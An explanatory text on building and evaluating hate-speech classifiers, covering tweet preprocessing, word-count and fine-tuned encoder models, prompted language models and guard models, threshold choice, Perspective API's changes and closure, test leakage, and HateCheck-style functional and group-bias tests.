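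Sentiment can mislead badly when used to measure stance. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* found that negative sentiment was less common in tweets defending the whites-only town of Orania than in tweets opposing it. A researcher who treated negativity as hostility would have concluded that the town's critics were more hateful. A stance classifier would have separated the two sides correctly, but it would not have identified the hate either, because people can oppose a group's demands without attacking its members.

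## Building a hate-speech classifier

A developer needs a classifier built to detect hate speech, because neither sentiment nor stance identifies it. The main methods are counting words, fine-tuning an encoder model and prompting a large language model. All three start from the tweet's text, which the developer may clean up first.

### Preparing a tweet

A developer who deletes user names, emoji, hashtags and links from a tweet can delete everything hateful about it. Suppose someone replies to a local news account with "@DoverNewsDesk Another boat landed this morning 🐀🐀 #SendThemBack", followed by a link. The writer uses the rats to insult the passengers and the hashtag to demand their removal, but the cleaned text is only "another boat landed this morning", which could be a news report.

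| Part of the tweet | Common treatment | What the treatment can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| User name | Replace with "@user" | Whom the writer is addressing, and any group or slur named in the account |
| Link | Delete, or replace with a placeholder | Whether it leads to a newspaper or an extremist site |
| Emoji | Delete, or replace with a name such as "rat" | An insult, or a sign that the writer is joking |
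| Hashtag | Delete, or split into words | A slogan; if the developer removes capitals first, the word boundaries too |
| Capitals | Convert to lower case | The difference between "Polish" and "polish", or "US" and "us" |
| Word endings | Cut back to a stem | The difference between "immigrants" and "immigration", which both become "immigr" |

Replacing user names protects privacy and stops a classifier from learning which accounts write or receive abuse, a serious risk in a corpus like Waseem and Hovy's. Stemming helps a word-count classifier by counting "deport", "deported" and "deporting" as the same word. But it also reduces "immigrants" and "immigration" to the same stem, so an attack on immigrants can look like criticism of immigration. Davidson and colleagues checked that their stemmer kept the short and long forms of a homophobic slur separate, because the long form was a much stronger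 sign of hate.

The last step is to split the text into tokens, the units that the classifier processes. In a word-count classifier, each word is usually one token, so "sendthemback" and a deliberate misspelling such as "refugeez" are new words with no learned weight. Encoder models split rare words into shorter pieces. BERT can divide "sendthemback" into "send", "them" and "back", but its original vocabulary lacks most emoji. It replaces each missing emoji with the same "unknown" marker, so the two rat emoji would look the same as two birthday cakes. Fasching and Lelkes describe Perspective API's model as working on characters with no fixed vocabulary, so it avoids this limitation.

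Tweets need little cleaning before they are given to recent models. Tonneau and colleagues did nothing to prepare tweets for each classifier beyond the model's own tokenisation. A developer who fine-tunes a model should still find out how its creators prepared their text and do the same, both when training the model and when using it.

### Counting words

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 shows how developers worked before encoder models. They converted each tweet to lower-case stems and counted the single words, pairs and triples in it. They then weighted the counts by a formula called TF-IDF, which in its basic form is:

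value = count in the tweet × log(number of tweets / number of tweets with the term)

One use of a rare word counts for more than one use of a common word. For example, if half of the 24,802 tweets contain "the" and only 25 contain "filth", one use of "the" has a value of log 2 ≈ 0.7 and one use of "filth" has a value of log 992 ≈ 6.9.

To these they added parts of speech, two readability scores, VADER's sentiment score, the numbers of characters, words and syllables, and indicators for hashtags, user names, retweets and links. Logistic regression multiplies each of these inputs, or features, by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability:

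z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented tweet, only two features matter. "Filth" has a value of 6.9 and a weight of 0.3, "deport" has a value of 5.0 and a weight of 0.4, and the constant b is −3, so z = −3 + 2.07 + 2.0 = 1.07 and p ≈ 0.74. Davidson and colleagues trained one such model for each of their three classes and gave each tweet the label with the highest probability. They had also tried naive Bayes, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines. Logistic regression and support vector machines did best, and they chose logistic regression because its probabilities are easier to examine.

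The classifier labelled almost 40% of the hateful tweets as offensive or harmless. It labelled offensive or harmless tweets as hateful much less often, but precision for hate was still only 0.44 because of the relative sizes of the classes in the released corpus.

| Annotators' label | Tweets | Share the classifier called hateful | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | 61% | 870 |
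| Offensive | 19,190 | 5% | 960 |
| Neither | 4,163 | 2% | 80 |

More than half of the tweets the classifier labelled hateful were not, because it mislabelled 5% of offensive tweets as hateful and there were 13 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones. Davidson and colleagues trained the final model on the whole corpus and then used it to label the same tweets. If the published figures come from that run, they overstate how well the classifier would have done on new tweets.

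The classifier's errors depended on the words a tweet contained. Tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs got the highest hate scores. One tweet said that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States, but the classifier labelled it harmless because its only negative word was "filth". It also flagged harmless tweets that mentioned race or sexuality, including a gay man's praise for an openly queer actor. Some apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes, such as labelling a tweet hateful when it only swore about curiosity.

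Counting short word sequences also loses the structure of longer sentences. In "Refugees are not, whatever the papers tell you, vermin", "not" is too far from "vermin" for any two- or three-word sequence to contain both, so the classifier scores the sentence much as it would if the writer meant the insult.

### Fine-tuning an encoder model

An encoder model represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the other tokens in the text, so it can connect "not" with "vermin" even when other words separate them. BERT learned to do this by predicting hidden words in Wikipedia and a large collection of books. This training teaches it a good deal about English before it processes any labelled tweets.

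To turn BERT into a hate-speech classifier, a developer adds a small classification layer. The tokeniser puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the model's final numbers for this marker, h, serve as a summary of the whole tweet. The new layer converts them into a probability in the same way as logistic regression:

z = b + w · h

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The smaller version of BERT represents the marker with 768 numbers, so the layer adds only 769 parameters to a model of about 110 million. *xList-Hate* uses this design for its encoder baselines. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to reduce the error on labelled tweets. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which developers also use with soft labels:

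loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a hateful tweet and 0 for any other. For a hateful tweet, the loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9, 1.61 at p = 0.2 and 4.61 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. The software averages the loss over a small batch of tweets, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats the process for a few passes through the corpus.

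When hate is rare, a model can reach a low average loss by giving nearly every tweet a low score. Developers often correct for this by multiplying the loss for each class by a weight:

weight = number of tweets / (number of classes × tweets in the class)

Weighting each class in inverse proportion to its frequency in Davidson's corpus gives 5.8 for hateful tweets, 2.0 for harmless ones and 0.43 for offensive ones. In training, a mistake on a hateful tweet counts about 13 times as much as one on an offensive tweet. As a result, the classifier usually misses fewer hateful tweets but flags more harmless ones.

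Class weights also change what a score means. Suppose there are two classes and a mistake on a hateful tweet costs w times as much as one on any other. For tweets whose true chance of being hateful is q, the score that minimises the loss is:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If a developer gives hateful tweets ten times the weight of other tweets in training (w = 10), a tweet that has a 10% chance of being hateful gets a score of 0.53. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it, although nine out of ten such tweets are not hateful. Anyone using class weights therefore needs to choose a new threshold or correct the scores.

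Fine-tuned language models quickly replaced classifiers based on word counts. *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) compared several ways of attaching a classifier to BERT and reported better precision, recall and F1 than earlier methods. The best results came from combining information from all of BERT's layers. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) still describes BERT-style encoders as the leading method on hate-speech benchmarks.

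BERT was trained on encyclopaedia articles and books, which contain little of the abusive language people use online. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) therefore continued this training on English comments from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This step needs no labels, because the model again learns by predicting hidden words. The extra text came to about 43 million tokens, according to *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021). Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned HateBERT and ordinary BERT on three labelled corpora, for offensive language, abusive language and hate speech, and HateBERT did better on all three. When they trained on one corpus and tested on another, the results depended on how well the corpora's definitions matched. Further training on abusive text can teach a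 model new vocabulary, but it doesn't determine which definition of hate the model applies.

### Prompting and guard models

Tonneau and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 zero-shot, sending it each tweet with a definition of hate speech and a list of five common forms: threats, dehumanisation, support for hateful entities, derogation and animosity. They instructed the model to treat a post as non-hate if it attacked no identity group or was merely offensive, political or profane, and to answer with a single digit, 1 for hate or 0 for non-hate.

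A developer who wants a score as well as a yes-or-no verdict can ask the model for a number, as Fasching and Lelkes did with four language models. Some models also give the probability of "yes" and "no" as the next word, which can serve as a score. The answers may vary between runs. Tonneau and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which makes the model's word choice partly random, while Fasching and Lelkes set the temperature to 0 where they could.

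Irrelevant details in a prompt can also affect the labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) prompted four language models to answer as people with each of 16 personality types, and the labels varied with both the model and the personality. On Davidson's corpus, the models' labels often differed from more than 70% of the human labels. At least two of the four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the labels from larger ones may vary less. Such a high rate of disagreement also suggests that the models applied different categories from the annotators.

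Guard models differ in the input they take and the answer they give. Meta's Llama Guard 3 takes a message and a list of forbidden categories, and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the code of the category. Meta made it to check conversations with chatbots rather than tweets. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a written policy, and returns "yes" if the text breaks the policy and "no" if it doesn't. The probability of "yes" can serve as a score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also takes the developer's own policy, but generates reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous rule, but it makes each answer slower.

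OpenAI's hosted moderation model doesn't let the user supply a policy. It returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each category on a fixed list. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service is free and has 13 categories.

### Turning a score into a decision

If a score is an accurate probability, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

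A platform that considers a wrongful deletion four times as bad as a missed hateful tweet should delete only tweets that score above 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

Few scores are accurate probabilities, however. Perspective's scores, for example, assume that half of all comments are toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Suppose such a score were perfectly accurate for an even mix. A score of 0.9 would then mean odds of nine to one that a comment is toxic. On a website where only 1% of comments are toxic, the correct odds would be:

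9 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09

That is a probability of about 8%, so a moderator who deleted every comment with this score would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. It is safer to choose a threshold by labelling a random sample of the posts the classifier will process and measuring precision and recall at each threshold. This sample must be separate from the final test set, because a threshold chosen on the test posts may work better on them than on new posts.

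### Comparing the methods

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests all the recent methods on the same four corpora. HateXplain, Davidson's corpus and *Measuring Hate Speech* contain posts by people, while HateBenchSet contains texts written by language models. The table shows the F1 scores (%) and speeds of some of the detectors.

| Detector | Method | HateXplain | HateBenchSet | Davidson | *Measuring Hate Speech* | Average | Texts per second |
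|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompting | 79.1 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompting | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 13.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompting | 81.6 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 5.4 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | Fine-tuned encoder | 71.7 | 82.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 78.5 | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Prompting | 83.6 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 8.3 |
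| DeBERTa-v3 | Fine-tuned encoder | 71.3 | 88.9 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 520 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 79.7 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 74.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Hosted moderation model | 75.6 | 84.3 | 76.8 | 57.8 | 73.6 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompting | 87.5 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 73.1 | 1.5 |

The detectors' averages differ by only eight points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's results differ by almost 40 across corpora. It came first on HateXplain and last on *Measuring Hate Speech*. The choice of corpus, and therefore of definition, affected the results more than the choice of method did. Much of the apparent accuracy probably reflects how closely a detector's criteria for hate match those of the people who labelled the test.

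The two encoders had different advantages. Cardiff-RoBERTa's developers fine-tuned it on 13 English hate-speech corpora, which may overlap with these tests. DeBERTa-v3 unsurprisingly did best on HateBenchSet, since Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 67,000 texts that language models had written and labelled. *From Specialization to Generalization* may rank encoders higher because on many benchmarks they train and test on parts of the same corpus, so they can learn how that corpus defines hate speech, whereas a prompted model has only the instructions.

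All these scores also overstate how well the detectors would work in real moderation, because Zhang and colleagues removed posts labelled offensive. The detectors therefore only had to separate hate from harmless text, without the insults and swearing that caused most of the false positives in 2017. Tonneau and colleagues found that both trained classifiers and GPT-5.1 did much worse on a representative sample of tweets.

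None of the comparisons includes the strongest language models of late 2026, and it is uncertain how much they would improve the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged two points lower than the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged nearly eight points lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more capable model can't match inconsistent labels any better, and it may apply its own definition more firmly. A useful test of current models would need carefully checked labels and a prompt containing the annotators' rules.

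The source of the labels can also affect which detector scores best. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared detectors on texts generated by newer language models and labelled by GPT-5-mini. It attributes the superior result of OpenAI's moderation model partly to OpenAI having also made GPT-5-mini.

The methods differ much more in cost than in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues paid $112 to run Claude Opus 4.6, $1.50 for DeepSeek V4-Flash and about 10 cents for OpenAI's moderation model. The speeds and running times suggest that each figure covers about 70,000 texts. The encoders ran on a single graphics processor, and Cardiff-RoBERTa took less than half a minute.

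Tonneau and colleagues counted 375 million tweets posted on one day in 2022. At the prices Zhang gives, classifying them all would cost about $600,000 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $8,000 with DeepSeek V4-Flash. At the speeds Zhang gives, two graphics processors running Cardiff-RoBERTa could classify them within a day. For a charity that checks 500 tweets a day, even Claude Opus 4.6 would cost less than a dollar a day, so the choice should depend on accuracy and convenience.

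Different systems also give different scores to the same text. Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, an incitement to act. They scored the sentences with two moderation services, four language models and Perspective. The average score was 0.94 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.51 from Perspective. The systems' averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 for sentences about Christians and from 0.42 to 0.94 for those about "woke people". Some of the systems flagged even praise for a group if the sentence used a slur, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work.

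The averages somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the scores are not on a common scale. Two systems could rank the sentences identically and still have very different averages. Still, a platform that switched from Perspective to Mistral without changing its threshold would delete far more posts. A new threshold would not remove the differences in how the systems treat particular groups. Individual systems also perform better on texts about some groups than others. Llama Guard 3's F1 on HateBenchSet was 92.8% for texts about Christians but 63.5% for texts about straight people.

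A hate-speech policy is still easiest to change when it is written in a prompt. A platform that decides to add veterans to the groups it protects can apply the new rule within minutes, although it needs to test the result. A hosted model with fixed categories can't adopt the rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how detectors handle newer subjects, including vaccines, masks, old age and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected between 1% and 5% of the posts labelled hateful on these four subjects. Several of the subjects don't involve a characteristic that most definitions of hate speech protect, so the model may have correctly followed an ordinary definition, and rewriting the prompt might have solved much of the problem. Fine-tuning on just 540 examples that language models had written and labelled raised F1 from 61.1% to 72.7% for Cardiff-RoBERTa and from 61.0% to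 76.7% for a small Llama model.

A developer can also combine prompting with fine-tuning by training an encoder on a language model's labels, as Hakimi and colleagues did with their TikTok comments. The encoder has a low running cost, and if the policy changes, the language model can relabel the data, which would take people months.

### Perspective API and the cost of depending on it

For almost a decade, many researchers relied on Perspective API instead of using these methods themselves. It grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* examines it as an example of how a company's technical choices come to govern speech on other websites. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues say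 it succeeded in research because it was free and fast, covered 18 languages, and came from a well-known company that published more about its system than most competitors did. Once benchmarks used it, other researchers had to use it too to get comparable results.

Jigsaw's Perspective returns scores for toxicity and five related attributes: severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Identity attack is the closest to hate speech. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but annotators could call a comment toxic if only one of these applied. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

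Perspective's design also limits it. It scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom or in reply to what. It scores only the first 501 characters, which hardly matters for ordinary tweets but does for longer posts. Its performance also depends on the language. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive English word scored 0.97 and its Hindi equivalent 0.10. Tonneau and colleagues nevertheless found that its identity-attack score ranked hateful tweets better than the most popular free classifiers did in all eight languages they tested, although its average precision for English was only 0.11.

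Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Each sentence is split in two, and the model under test must continue the first half, the prompt. Perspective scored 21,744 of the prompts as toxic when the dataset came out in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Around 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way.

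Jigsaw may have corrected earlier mistakes, so the new scores were not necessarily worse, but comparing them with old ones was misleading. Researchers with a new method for making language models less toxic would score its output with the current version of Perspective, then copy the results for rival methods from an older paper. Because later versions gave lower scores, the new method would appear to be an improvement even if it did nothing. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one method published only months earlier, and its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

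Published rankings changed as well. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, had added models at different times and kept their original toxicity scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models with the same version of the scoring tool, the share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of them, and 24 changed places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd. The models with the least toxic output barely moved, but many comparisons lower in the ranking were unreliable.

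Some researchers used Perspective both to label a language model's training data and to evaluate the finished model. If Perspective wrongly treated a dialect as toxic, a model that had learned to avoid that dialect would score better. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular, because the evaluation can't reveal errors that are also in the training labels. The test that favoured OpenAI's moderation model carried a similar risk, because it used labels from GPT-5-mini.

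Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026, citing advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and its own wish to work on other problems. It will not help users switch to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement or score new text to compare with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released identifiers instead of the texts, which respects the datasets' licences but means that anyone who wants the texts must get them from the original source. They also ask Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

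They mainly conclude that researchers should own the tools they measure with, and they set out ten requirements for a replacement. The five technical requirements are that the tool should have fixed, citable versions, have an exact definition of what it measures, take account of context, show how much people disagree about a text, and have its performance reported separately for each language. The other five concern its management. It should be independent of companies and of the systems it tests, be open to inspection, use definitions agreed with the communities affected, undergo regular outside audits, and have several sources of funding.

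According to Hartmann and colleagues, no existing classifier meets even the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most popular free alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name users enter to call it. Researchers who use guard models rarely record their prompts carefully enough for others to repeat the study, but a team can solve this by publishing its prompt.

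Some of the requirements also conflict. Considering context means collecting more information about writers and their targets, which puts their privacy at risk. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They have not built the system they propose or estimated its cost. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its rivals, since its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

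Because a scoring service can change, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score, rescoring old texts before comparing them with new ones, and keeping a control set to detect changes. A team using a hosted model could rescore the same 500 tweets every month, and rescore everything else if those scores change. A team using an open-weight model can store a copy, so the scores will change only if the team changes the model, the prompt or the settings.

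## Testing a classifier before trusting it

A classifier with a published F1 of 0.93 may miss most of the hate in new tweets, because the score depends as much on the test as on the classifier. The easiest test uses tweets held back from the training corpus. A classifier that does well on it may still fail on another corpus, on sentences written to test it, or on a random sample of everything people post, which is the hardest test.

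### How a held-out test leaks

A held-out test is valid only if no information about the test tweets reaches the classifier during training. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, checked the two neural networks with the best published results on Twitter hate speech. The networks' developers had trained and tested both on Waseem and Hovy's corpus and reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%, but in both cases information about the test tweets had leaked into training.

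Badjatiya and colleagues built the first network in 2017 and trained it in two stages. The first stage learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, using the labels of the tweets that contained it. The second learned to classify tweets from these numbers. The researchers excluded the test tweets only from the second stage, so the numbers already reflected the test labels.

Agrawal and Awekar, who published the second network in 2018, had tripled the hateful tweets because there were so few. This technique, called oversampling, is common, but they copied the tweets before splitting the corpus. If a developer triples the hateful tweets and then sets aside a random 15% of the corpus for testing, each hateful test tweet has a 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98% chance of having an identical copy in the training set. A program could catch nearly all the hateful tweets in such a test by memorising the training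 set.

The corpus's few prolific authors caused a third leak. Two of them had written 65% of the hateful tweets still available in late 2018. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised only these two people would reach an F1 of 87%. They therefore split the corpus again so that no author had tweets in both parts. The table shows macro-F1 for both networks, with three classes (racist, sexist and neither) in the first two rows and two classes (hateful and harmless) in the last two.

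| Test | Badjatiya's network | Agrawal and Awekar's network |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Features or copies from training tweets only | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| No author in both parts | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| Another corpus, HatEval | 47.5% | 47.2% |

The third row probably exaggerates how much the networks had relied on recognising authors. At least 85% of each class had to stay in the training set, so the person who wrote nearly all the racist tweets had to stay there too. The networks therefore learned about racism almost entirely from one person's tweets and had to find it in other people's, and better test design can't make up for training data that narrow.

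Arango and colleagues also built a more varied corpus by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson's corpus. When the training and test sets had no users in common, the macro-F1 scores on this corpus were 78.4% and 75.8%.

This check requires knowing which tweets share an author. HatEval's creators declined to give Arango and colleagues that information, citing privacy and their view that detection should concern language rather than users. Arango and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, in which the creators disclose at least whether a few people wrote a large share of the posts.

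### Another corpus, another year

Testing on a second corpus removes most of these leaks, because the second corpus usually has different authors, topics and search terms. When the two networks were trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, they found only about 13% of the hateful tweets in HatEval, and their F1 for hate was about 21%. They reached 52.8% and 62.3% when trained on the more varied corpus, which was half the size.

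Arango and colleagues take this as evidence that a better spread of authors helps a classifier to generalise. They may be right, but the new corpus also included Davidson's topics and vocabulary, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. The new scores aren't good either. About 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59%. One network scored below that and the other barely above it.

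Earlier transfer tests gave similar results. Gröndahl and colleagues tried Badjatiya's network on two other Twitter corpora, where its F1 was 33% and 47%. Networks trained on tweets scored below 10% on Wikipedia comments and posts from the question-and-answer site Formspring, and 15% on YouTube comments. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* reports that macro-F1 fell by more than 30 points between Twitter corpora. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that a classifier's design matters less than its training data and labelling criteria.

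A classifier may score low on a second corpus because the two corpora define hate differently. For example, a classifier that correctly ignores profanity would do badly on OLID, where all profanity counts as offensive. One way to check is to relabel about a hundred of the apparent errors under the definition used in training. If the classifier was right on most of them, the problem is the mismatch in definitions.

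A random split also hides the effect of time. If a corpus covers a year that included a terrorist attack, a random split puts tweets about the attack in both parts, so the classifier can learn that week's slogans and then be tested on them. In use, a classifier labels only tweets written after its training data. A fairer split would train it on tweets from January to September and test it on those from October to December. This requires a date for each tweet, which a corpus released without tweet IDs may not provide.

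Zhang and colleagues got poor results on newer subjects, such as vaccines, but those subjects also stretched the definition of hate, so the results don't show how much difference time makes.

### HateCheck and its 29 tests

An F1 score shows little about which kinds of tweet a classifier gets wrong. Functional tests show this because each consists of short cases written to check one ability. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines 29 such tests into a suite for English hate-speech classifiers.

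They began with 59 possible tests, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They dropped any that needed images or the rest of a conversation, and any whose correct label was in dispute, such as tests of humour. Of the remaining tests, 18 contain hate, including threats, slurs, hateful questions and words with altered spellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

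Röttger and colleagues generated most of the cases from templates, filling a gap in each with the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.93. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Röttger and colleagues removed these and every other case from the same templates. Of the remaining 3,728 cases, 68.8% were hateful.

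They tried the suite on four classifiers in the winter of 2020–21. Two were BERT models they had fine-tuned on Davidson's and Founta's corpora. The other two were commercial: Perspective's identity-attack score and a service called SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Example | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
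| Dehumanisation | "[Group] are scum" | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit hate | "[Group] belong in a zoo" | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate with spaces inside words | "k i l l" | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Harmless profanity | Swearing about lost keys | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
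| All 29 tests | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

A program that flagged everything would have classified 68.8% of the cases correctly, more than either BERT model. SiftNinja did well on harmless cases only because it flagged so little. The other three classifiers failed most of the cases with reclaimed slurs and most of those with quoted hate.

The two BERT models had almost identical macro-F1 scores on held-out tweets from their own corpora, 70.8% and 70.3%, but their errors on HateCheck differed. The model trained on Davidson's tweets labelled most neutral mentions of a group hateful. It correctly classified 35% of the template cases about women and about 70% of those about any other group. The model trained on Founta's tweets did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37%. Perspective scored between 79% and 81% for every group.

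These results are now out of date. Vidgen and colleagues soon reported that the last classifier from *Learning from the Worst* correctly classified 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases and 93% of its harmless ones. They warned that the test was not fully independent, because some of their annotators had written training texts to exploit the same weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

A classifier fine-tuned on the test suite may pass it without improving in general. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) points out that such a classifier can still miss hate against a group the suite doesn't cover. The paper recommends holding back whole tests or whole groups from the fine-tuning and judging the classifier on those.

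Even when a classifier passes fairly, the result has limited value. Röttger and colleagues stress that the tests can reveal particular weaknesses, but a good result shows only that those weaknesses are absent. The test cases are also short and clear, averaging eight or nine words, and they don't change as people invent new insults.

### Tests for other languages

HateCheck's protected groups and phrases come from Britain and the United States, so translating the sentences isn't enough to test a classifier for another region. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted the suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese in *SEAHateCheck*. Local experts chose the protected groups using each country's laws as a guide. The groups in the versions for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, native speakers corrected them,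 and the team dropped tests that had no local equivalent, such as the one for reclaimed slurs. Three native speakers then checked a sample of 16,415 cases. The 13,579 that all three judged natural and correctly labelled became the test set.

OpenAI's o3 did best without further training, with an F1 between 80% in Thai and 89% in Indonesian. Smaller open models varied far more, ranging from 54% to 77% in Tagalog. Counterspeech and negation were the hardest tests, as they had been for most of the English classifiers five years earlier.

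Fine-tuning on local social media posts didn't always help. The score of Google's open model Gemma rose from 83% to 89% in Vietnamese but fell from 77% to 65% in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues tested Mandarin with an earlier suite made for Singapore, and they suggest that its disguised spellings were rare in the fine-tuning data.

Ng and colleagues also had a language model write almost 20,000 extra cases, which was much cheaper than translating templates. Native speakers rated how well 100 cases per language matched the ability they were supposed to test. The average was 0.47 in Indonesian and 0.70 in Thai, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer who generates tests this way therefore can't tell from a wrong answer which ability the classifier lacks.

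### Changing only the group

Templates also allow a more precise test of bias, in which only the group changes. The idea goes back to *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018), which filled templates with the names of different groups to see whether a toxicity classifier reacted to the name alone. Dixon and colleagues didn't have people check the labels of their sentences, but Röttger and colleagues later did.

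Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the idea to four current language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The test used the 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful. All four models did very well on HateCheck as a whole, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages correct for hateful and harmless cases) between 95% and 97%.

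For each group, Wang and Song then calculated an excess error:

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups in the same sentences

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences (9.2%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 0.9% for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, while MiniMax missed hardly any of the sentences about women. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare hate against different groups would undercount misogyny, and the overall score would not show this.

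The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hateful because it targeted them as a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 missed. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the label, but it shows what a moderator would be told.

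Part of the difference may be reasonable. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas few people would write "that trans person" unless the identity mattered to them. A human reader might also see a threat against "that woman" as less clearly about the group. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the excess error for women to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. It also raised Hy4's excess error for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, so Hy4 treated immigration status as unprotected.

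The same method can also show that a classifier is less biased than it first appears. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were identical except for the group named, the difference was only 3.6 points. Much of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups but not others.

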